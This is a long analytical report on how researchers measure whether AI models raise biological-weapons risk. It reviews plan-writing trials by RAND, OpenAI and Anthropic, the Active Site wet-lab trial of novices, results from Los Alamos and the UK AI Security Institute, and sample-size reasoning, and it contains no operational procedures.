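Other researchers asked participants to write plans instead of answering questions. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) describes an exercise in which 36 people of varied backgrounds worked in teams of three to plan a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Experts judged how viable the plans were. Compared with plans from the internet-only teams, plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were public versions from 2023 with their safeguards in place, and refusals hindered participants.

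OpenAI removed that obstacle in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by using a research version of GPT-4 that was more willing to answer. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use the model. Graders marked the written answers out of 10. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than those without it, while students with the model scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these gains was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each arm, the study could have missed a modest effect.

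The experts seemed to gain more than the students. Experts may ask better questions and notice more of the AI's mistakes, though people often assume that AI helps beginners most because they have the most to learn. The gains in this study are too uncertain to show which effect is stronger.

### Anthropic's trials

Few developers have published trials like these. In July 2025, *Human uplift trials* (2025), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study 18 months earlier.

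Anthropic had reported that trial in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten outside contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the group with the stronger Claude Opus 4 63%, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points. Anthropic calculated a 2.53-fold uplift from Opus 4.

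In its threat analysis, Anthropic had treated uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The 5-times threshold was unreachable in this trial, because the Internet-only group averaged 25% and even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's second criterion for significant additional risk was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was unreachable too.

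In a second series of trials, biologists with PhD-level training had to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. At least in the latest trial, they had no background in weapons or defense. The rubric included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Model that participants used | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Days allowed |
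|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 3 |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, just below the 2 times that it had said in advance would be an important signal. The uplift for Opus 4 was 1.82 times, but the later trial gave participants more days, which complicates the comparison. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 66.8% on the rubric, against 49.8% for those with Opus 4, but the Internet-only group also did better with more time. The published ratios imply that this group averaged about 34% in the later trial and 27% in the earlier one. The higher baseline held the ratio down even though the AI-assisted score rose by 17 points.

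In the trial of Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April 2026, 12 people used that model, 10 used Opus 4.6 and 6 had only the internet. The protocols written with Mythos Preview scored significantly higher than those of the internet-only group, averaging about 64% of the available points against about 37%. The two best protocols had notably few mistakes, but no participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures. Anthropic's account of this trial gives the earlier Opus 4.5 figure as 5.6 failures, not 5.8, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

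The pass mark matters more, because Anthropic changed it between models. In November, Anthropic said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal of increasing capability. The Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3 would have met that standard, but by April Anthropic was looking for fewer than 1.8. It had warned in November that the old threshold was very conservative and might change, and a protocol with four critical failures does fail. Still, changing the threshold makes it harder to tell from the verdicts whether the models are getting more dangerous, so the average number of failures is more informative.

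Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol by itself five times. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols biologists wrote with the model's help, and each ranked in the top half of the participants' results. Since the typical biologist with the model did no better than the model alone, it is not obvious that the biologists' training contributed much. However, the best biologist's protocol had two critical failures, compared with three to five in the model's own attempts.

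In other trials, participants had to produce something more original. Ten biologists spent up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview devising a catastrophic scenario, and graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help. In June 2026, Anthropic gave the same kind of task to five teams using Claude Mythos 5. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic describes no Internet-only group for either trial, so the "uplift" in them is a judgment by participants or graders, not a measured difference. Anthropic reports significant uplift from a chemistry trial that did have an Internet-only group, but that group consisted of three people.

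Anthropic ran two exercises in which teams of specialists and teams of generalists all used AI on a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic suggested that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. When it repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 for a report in September, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The specialists' edge came from noticing technical details and redirecting the model. Anthropic observed more generally that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors, and that other users carry those errors forward.

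This work depends heavily on a few people's opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment, agrees that the model probably does not cross the higher threshold for novel weapons. But it notes that the evaluations behind that conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemistry, and objects that no third party checked the result. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a score of zero.

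### Why the plan-writing studies disagree

The obvious explanation is that models improved. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes this argument, presenting its trials as an update to a similarly designed 2023 experiment that found no significant difference. Anthropic's own series of trials provides good support for it. When Deloitte applied its updated rubric to plans from an earlier trial, the uplift from Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 times, well below the 2.53 times for Opus 4.

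The studies also differ in that RAND's participants used models with safeguards, while Anthropic's used models without them. A null result with a model that refuses to help is weak evidence of what the model could contribute if it didn't refuse. But it may be the more relevant result for an attacker who has only the public version, provided the safeguards work as well in practice as they did in the study.

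The participants differed as well. OpenAI's experts and students had different apparent gains from the same model. Anthropic used contractors for the weapon-acquisition plans and biologists for the virus protocols, so we can't tell whether Opus 4.5 is less helpful than Opus 4 by comparing 1.97 times uplift for Opus 4.5 with 2.53 times for Opus 4. In the protocol trials, which used the same task, the later model did better.

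Differences in grading may explain as much as any of these factors. RAND's experts judged whether a plan as a whole was viable. Anthropic's rubrics give partial credit, so a participant who gets more steps right scores higher even if the plan would still fail. In the May 2025 trial, every participant, with or without AI, made at least one critical mistake. If Deloitte had counted only workable plans, it would have found none in either group, and the trial would have produced another null result.

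Partial credit is a sensible choice because it can reveal progress long before anyone produces a plan that works. But a score 2.5 times as high doesn't mean that success is 2.5 times as likely. If every step has to be right, going from a quarter of the steps to nearly two-thirds may leave the chance of success close to zero, while a smaller improvement near the top of the scale could raise it substantially.

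### What a graded plan can show

In all the plan-writing studies, graders judge only the written plan, and nobody carries it out. An expert can often recognize a step that could not work, so a low grade is fairly good evidence that a plan is bad, but a high grade means only that the expert found nothing wrong with it. Anthropic warned in its Opus 4.5 report that the quality of a written protocol may "correlate poorly to real-world execution". It added in its Mythos Preview report that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap, because the procedure is difficult for experts to carry out.

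Grades can also reflect how much detail an answer includes rather than how capable its writer is. Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than its predecessor on a written virology task that it did by itself. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the rubric gave points for, not to lower capability. When people write plans with AI, the same problem could raise their scores. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI made participants' responses longer, more likely to contain step-by-step lists, and slightly less clear. Under a rubric that gives credit for detail, some of that extra text could earn points without making the plan better.

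Graded plans do not always exaggerate the danger. Participants cannot correct a critical mistake after handing in a plan, but someone carrying out the work might see that a step had failed, ask the model why and try again. A plan-writing trial does not test whether they would notice the failure or whether the model would then give good advice. The trial by Hong and colleagues did include laboratory work with a model's help, using models from the same period as those in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, and the advantage that novices had on written tasks did not carry over to the core laboratory tasks.

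## What happened when novices used AI in a real laboratory

In a trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, the research nonprofit Active Site put 153 novices in a working laboratory for eight weeks without a teacher, gave about half of them AI, and measured what each group accomplished. The trial is the largest public one of its kind, and AI helped less than many experts had expected.

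### How the trial worked

Participants came from the Boston area and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Active Site paid them by the hour.

Each participant worked alone on five tasks. The warm-up was micropipetting (accurately measuring very small amounts of liquid). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production (using a harmless stand-in virus). The last task was RNA quantification (measuring how much of a particular RNA molecule a sample contained). Together, the tasks resemble the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

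The organizers told participants what to produce but not how. Participants had safety training but no instruction in the techniques or equipment, and they had to choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The 77 people in the AI group could use the web and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At first the best models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block hazardous exchanges, so those filters can't explain a weak result.

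The Internet-only arm had 76 people. The organizers blocked AI websites and the AI summaries in search engines, let participants read forums but not post on them, and banned both groups from studying the tasks at home. Four people in this arm later reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. So the leakage that the STREAM reporting standard warns about was probably small, if participants answered honestly.

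Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled them before assessment. After the study, the team cut the yield required for success in virus production to a fifth of the original, because participants had worked with small amounts of starting material. It made this change before anyone analyzing the data knew who had used AI, so it could not have chosen the new standard to favor one group.

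The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

### The planned results

The main outcome, which the team registered before participants began, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about 76% of the time.

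The team also planned to compare the groups on each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
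| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P-value of 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. But the test was lenient. The team tested only for a benefit from AI, not for harm, and did not adjust for testing several tasks, which raises the chance of a good result by luck. The team had registered both choices before it knew who was in which group.

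Another planned analysis included only the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 64 in each group. Among them, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). This comparison is less trustworthy than the full one because it leaves out people who gave up, and they may have done so because the work was going badly.

AI also seemed to save time on cell culture. People who used it succeeded about six days sooner on average than those who didn't, and their median number of attempts was three instead of four. The groups took about the same time on the other core tasks. The timing analysis was also planned, but it was exploratory.

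The main outcome provides very little evidence about small effects. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8% versus 6.6%. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

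The number of people who finished is also a real example of the dependence between steps described earlier. Participants needed working cells before they could try virus production, so the success rate for virus production reflects much of the difficulty of cell culture. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the Internet-only group would have managed both. At least 5.2% and 6.6% did, which suggests that the same capable or persistent people tended to succeed at both.

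### What later analyses added

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that combined all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all, and an effect larger than 2.62 is unlikely.

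For the core sequence, the same model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, although the raw figures favor the Internet-only arm. The results differ because the model bases its estimate for the hard tasks partly on evidence from the easier ones. This is reasonable if AI helps by similar amounts on different tasks. But more than three-quarters of all successes came from micropipetting and cell culture, and how much AI helps with those may not predict well how much it helps with cloning.

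The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed every step except final success at cloning. Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so an early lead can persist through the later steps. The first step in each task was only to report having started. AI may have been most useful for getting people past their initial confusion about what to do, which is a real benefit but not the same as making them competent. The team also preregistered one intermediate milestone per task, and those results were less one-sided. More of the AI group reached the milestones for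 cell culture, cloning and RNA quantification, but the groups were almost exactly tied on virus production, and none of the differences was significant.

Zhang and colleagues found a roughly 3.5-fold gain on written tasks, which is above the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task. Both studies used models from the same period, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain the gap.

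Before the trial's results were out, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial doesn't refute this claim, because its participants were beginners with limited time and no such motive. But if models could already guide almost anyone through the work, the AI group should have done much better.

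The trial also didn't test everything a person would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning task, and let participants work on the tasks separately instead of taking one product from start to finish. Success at all three core tasks therefore doesn't show that someone could run a whole project alone.

### Evidence from Los Alamos and the UK government

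*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller study run by Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a common three-day exercise, getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. Each person got up to two attempts.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without. The final difference was one person by either count. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would have hidden some of the difference between the groups. Because of that help, the success rates are also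 a poor guide to what novices can do alone.

The pilot is more useful for its observations, which revealed problems that no written exam would have. In early sessions, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press red buttons on machines that had no red button. Switching to o1 with its research mode seemed to fix this, but volunteers then complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

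The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported results that sound much more impressive. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests. Models overtook biologists with PhDs on AISI's open-ended biology questions in 2024 and scored up to 60% higher than them by 2025. On questions about troubleshooting experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who averaged 44% in biology. These are relative gains, so a score 90% higher than 44% is about 84%.

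AISI also tested non-experts, who used either AI or only the internet to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Like the headline figure from Zhang and colleagues, this is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean they were almost five times as likely to succeed. AISI's report doesn't give the success rates, which are needed to calculate that risk ratio. To use invented numbers, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 34%, a risk ratio of 3.4, but if half had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 82%, a risk ratio of only 1.6.

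This finding does not contradict the Active Site trial, because AISI measured the quality of written protocols. AISI scores protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. It checked the scores by having some of the protocols tried in a laboratory, which makes its grading more credible than grading by opinion alone.

AISI also reports that novices with access to a model succeeded at hard wet-lab tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The report gives no number of participants, success rate or result for a comparison group, so the finding isn't evidence of uplift. In the Active Site trial, 53 novices succeeded at cell culture with AI, which would look impressive without the comparison group, in which 42 succeeded without AI.

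The studies also differ greatly in how much they disclose about their methods. Hong and colleagues released their registered plans and analysis code, and the Los Alamos paper gives the result of every attempt by every participant. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is a good reason but leaves outsiders unable to check the work. AISI hopes to publish more about its laboratory studies, but until it does, the Active Site trial should count for much more than those studies.

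### Whether practical skill is a lasting barrier

A popular explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a model's written advice may not supply. The Los Alamos team says that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person and that people usually acquire tacit knowledge only through years of practice.

Researchers distinguish several kinds of tacit knowledge. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory needed to handle liquids without contaminating them. Weak tacit knowledge is judgment that experts could write down but usually don't. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a team whose members each know part of what the work requires.

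Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. Writing with colleagues at SecureBio, and drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they give these estimates:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
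| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the need for expert judgment is a real obstacle for novices, but they object that people lump it together with basic skills and so imagine one enormous barrier. They believe the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, which they argue are common. US universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and biomedical science a year, and about 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a contest in which even high-school teams engineer biological systems. They add that good instructions are widely available and that many procedures tolerate mistakes.

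The number of graduates is weak evidence because graduates, unlike an isolated novice, had teachers. The Active Site trial is a better test, and its cell culture results support Jia and colleagues. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on recognizing healthy cells, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the Internet-only arm succeeded without a mentor or AI. Half of that arm had succeeded after 45 days, compared with 31 days for half of the AI group, so "weeks without supervision" looks about right.

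The results for the other core tasks are harder to interpret. Fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at cloning or at virus production. This could mean that the skills take months to learn, as the table suggests for carrying out whole procedures, or that most novices would never acquire them alone. An eight-week trial can't show which is true. Much of the argument also depends on the claim that basic skills are enough for misuse, which the trial can't test.

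If judgment takes years to acquire, it matters whether models can supply it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, tested whether AI agents could use the records of real experiments to decide what to do next. Its 20 tasks come from drug discovery and genomics, and each has 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

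Unlike an expert, a novice usually can't supply such a hint, which is a reason to doubt that current models can fully replace an experienced scientist's judgment. The scoring may be a little harsh, though, because a laboratory's own decision isn't always the only sensible one. A novice following an established procedure also doesn't need to make research decisions as difficult as these.

At least one laboratory, AutoDNA in Shanghai, already leaves much of the handling to machines. Its AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and operate the equipment (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). Turner notes that people still built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved DNA but no cells or animals. The user of such a laboratory needs less tacit knowledge, but somebody else has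 to supply it, and the demonstrations don't show that a novice could use the system for dangerous work.

### How participants used the models

The trial could understate how much the same models would help more practiced users. METR stresses that a trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that people may take months to learn to use a model well or to build useful tools around it.

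Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with AI than with any single website. But total use varied among participants, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments).

Hong and colleagues also report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. This looks like a missed opportunity, since a photo can show what a novice doesn't know how to describe. AISI tested models on troubleshooting from images, with questions worded as a novice might ask them, and found that models first beat experts in mid-2025. The true share who never uploaded an image may be lower than 40%, because the count leaves out Claude, whose records didn't include uploaded files. Claude accounted for about a quarter of the group's AI use.

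Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more did better, as they might have if poor use of the models were the main problem. Neither the amount of text exchanged per session nor the number of images uploaded predicted success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyze. The researchers had not planned either comparison in advance.

The study could easily have missed a useful benefit, because the interval for heavier use runs from a moderate disadvantage to more than double the odds of success. Heavy use is also hard to interpret, since people who are struggling have more questions to ask. AISI's opposite finding has a similar problem, because its heavier users might have succeeded because they were more determined. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use AI more or less, or to receive more or less training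 in it.

Neither prior experience with AI nor prior experience with biology made a clear difference to how much people gained from access to AI. Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted who succeeded at cell culture, but people with high and low scores benefited about equally from AI. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that one kind of novice gained a lot while the rest gained nothing, although it was too small to rule that out.

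Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. One plausible reason is that watching someone perform a technique teaches things that text does not, which fits the view that much of the missing knowledge was physical. But each AI model was counted separately, so votes for AI could be split among several models while votes for instructional videos could all go to YouTube.

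Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users' change of opinion probably reflected their experience with the models and not just tiredness with the work.

### Wrong advice in the cloning task

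The novices found, at least in part, that the models were often wrong. Hong and colleagues had noticed this in the transcripts, where models gave good step-by-step help with cell culture but frequently made errors in the DNA analysis needed for cloning. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a closer analysis of the cloning task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right components from a set of DNA fragments and pick a suitable method for joining them. A language model should be most useful for these choices because they require reading and reasoning, not manual skill.

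According to the original records, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those appeared to have requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed. If those figures are correct, 44 people had what they needed and then failed at the lab work, which would be strong evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was the problem.

But many of the 56 had requested several components, of which the right ones were only some. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore read the participants' notebooks to see what each person had actually used in their last attempt:

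| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used the wrong components and another four used the wrong method, so those 31 could not have succeeded however skillful they were. Only 17 had a workable plan and still failed.

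Most of the failures among the 60 people who requested materials came from bad plans. Only 29 of them started with the right plan, and 12 of those succeeded. That 41% success rate suggests that novices with the right plan had a fair chance of carrying it out. The success rate among all 60 was 20%, which would make it look as if four out of five novices couldn't do the physical work if we assumed that nearly all of them had a workable plan.

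Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate for the hands-on work could be "as high as" 41%, which is the rate among the 29 people with workable plans. Nobody knows how the other 31, whose plans were unworkable, would have done with good ones. If they had been just as capable at the bench, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded. If none of them could have done the work, the number would have stayed at 12. People who chose the right components were probably more careful or more able than average, so the rest would probably have done worse than 41%.

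Looking only at the last attempt may also inflate the figure. Someone might choose the right components, make a mistake at the bench, wrongly blame the components and switch to others. Based on the notebook, that person would be counted as having a bad plan, even though the first attempt failed because of poor manual skill. Removing such people from the 29 makes the remaining group look more successful.

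The reanalysis still weakens the case that tacit knowledge is the whole explanation, and it also helps explain the lack of uplift. The Internet-only arm had to make the same choices without AI, and 18% of its members succeeded at cloning, slightly more than in the AI group. AI could produce uplift only if its advice on components was better than what people could work out from the web, and in mid-2025 it evidently was not. If good advice had produced 25 successes, the AI group's rate would have been 32%, 1.75 times that of the Internet-only arm. That is the optimistic end of the range, but a much smaller gain would still have changed how people read the trial.

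AISI saw a similar weakness in its own tests that year. Models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble them into a complete design, sometimes putting them in the wrong order. A person in the trial who relied on such a design could not easily have spotted the error.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because novices write many bad prompts. If a model can infer what a confused beginner needs, the beginner's skill with AI matters less.

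SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* offers more evidence of progress on this kind of work. It describes three computer-based tasks, including writing code to make a laboratory robot carry out an assembly procedure. Every model tested beat the median human expert on at least some of the work.

The newer models give better advice, but nobody has yet published a trial of the same size showing what novices can do with them. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that such a trial could find greater uplift, which seems likely for cloning in particular. Better advice about components would not have helped the 17 people who had a workable plan and failed anyway, but a model that could recognize what had gone wrong at the bench might have.

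## The size and cost of a laboratory trial, and how soon its result is out of date

The Active Site trial ran in a laboratory for eight weeks, and only nine of its 153 participants completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, a trial can easily miss a real effect. The planners had calculated the sample size they needed, but they expected far more participants to succeed.

### How many people a trial needs

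Hong and colleagues planned for a statistical power of 90%, so the trial would have a 90% chance of detecting a benefit if AI helped as much as they expected. They chose a one-sided test at the 5% level, which means that if AI made no difference, there would be only about a 5% chance of a significant result in its favor.

The number of people required depends on the success rates in the two groups, which the planners had to guess. They based their guesses on pilot simulations:

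| Task | Expected, Internet only | Expected, with AI | Actual, Internet only | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The standard formula for the number of people in each arm is:

n = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

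Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and p̄ is their average. The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 1.282 from the 90% power. The square roots reflect how much results vary by chance.

With the planners' rates for all three tasks, p̄ is 0.296. The first term in the brackets is 1.062 and the second is 0.804. The square of their sum is 3.48, and dividing that by 0.216² gives 74.6, so the trial needed 75 people per arm. Active Site aimed to recruit 160 people in total, in case some dropped out, and enrolled 153.

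Now suppose that AI doubles the success rate from the 6.6% that the Internet-only arm achieved to 13.2%. The two terms are 0.695 and 0.538, the square of their sum is 1.52, and dividing that by 0.066² gives a required sample of 349 people per arm. The total is about 700 people, more than four times as many as the trial had.

The number of participants needed grows so quickly because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the arms, and doubling a small rate makes only a small difference. Detecting a doubling from 30% to 60% would take only 46 people per arm. The planners' serious mistake was therefore to expect most novices to manage cloning and nearly half to manage virus production. Their guess for cell culture in the Internet-only arm was almost exactly right.

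Even 349 people per arm is slightly too few. The formula assumes a test that works poorly when successes are rare, and the team switched to one that works better in that case but usually needs more people. A two-sided test, which also checks whether AI lowers the success rate, would have needed 92 people per arm instead of 75 under the original plan, and about 430 instead of 349 to detect the doubling.

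After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the actual Internet-only success rate of 6.6%. They estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success (a success rate of about 12%), and a 73% chance if AI tripled them (about 17%).

### What forecasters expected

The planners weren't unusually optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey in which 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast the trial's main result before it was known. Their median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it.

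The last column of this table applies the sample-size formula to each group's median forecasts:

| Who made the estimate | Internet only | With AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 118 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 281 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 388 |

Every group expected AI to help, and every set of forecasts implies a larger trial than Active Site ran. But the forecasts came too late to change the plan, because Active Site approached the forecasters in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over.

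The virologists know this work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, though, so the gap between the groups could be partly luck.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents, now knowing the results, re-estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right for such an imprecise result. Respondents said a bigger effect would change their estimates more, to a median of 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

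### What the null result excludes

Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double a novice's odds of finishing or to make no difference. With 36% power, the trial would fail to find a significant effect 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it made no difference. Someone told only that the result wasn't significant should therefore lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to 40%. The actual figures are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because the AI group did slightly worse, but they are still far from showing that AI had no effect.

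The trial is more informative about large effects. The 95% interval for the risk ratio has an upper limit of 2.62, and the statistical model that pooled all five tasks happens to give the same limit for a typical task. Both results are strong evidence against a fivefold effect. But the trial didn't exclude the ratio of 2.15 that the planners had expected (40.4% divided by 18.8%) or the 2.25 implied by the forecasters' medians.

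In percentage points, the trial did exclude the 21.6-point gain that its planners expected and the 15-point gain implied by the forecasts. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points in favor of the Internet-only arm to 6.9 points in favor of AI. So few people succeeded without AI that doubling their number would add only 6.6 points.

The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models wouldn't have made a single novice likely to succeed. But if many people tried, a ratio just under the limit would mean about two and a half times as many successes. Hong and colleagues call the average uplift "likely modest", which fits their central estimate of 1.42 better than it fits the top of the interval.

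### Other choices that can hide or inflate an effect

A larger trial can still give the wrong answer if its design is poor. SecureBio warns that people may read a result as showing no risk when the trial's design can't detect the risk.

A trial needs more participants if even a few people in the Internet-only group get help from AI. To prevent this, Active Site blocked AI tools for that group, blocked email and messaging, and put the two groups in separate spaces. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, but a tenth of the Internet-only group secretly used it and benefited fully, that group's rate would rise to about 7.3%. Detecting the remaining difference would take about 440 people per group instead of 349.

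Strictly blocking AI tools makes the comparison clean but less realistic, since search engines now show AI summaries to everyone. The trial measured what AI adds to a web without AI tools. A new model would presumably add less for people who already get AI answers in their search results.

Training also affects the result. Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using AI, with exercises on uploading images, handling documents and dealing with false answers. The examples were general, so participants still had to work out how to apply the lessons to their experiments. Hong and colleagues suggest more training in future trials. That would give a better estimate of what a practiced user could do, but a worse estimate of what a typical beginner does now.

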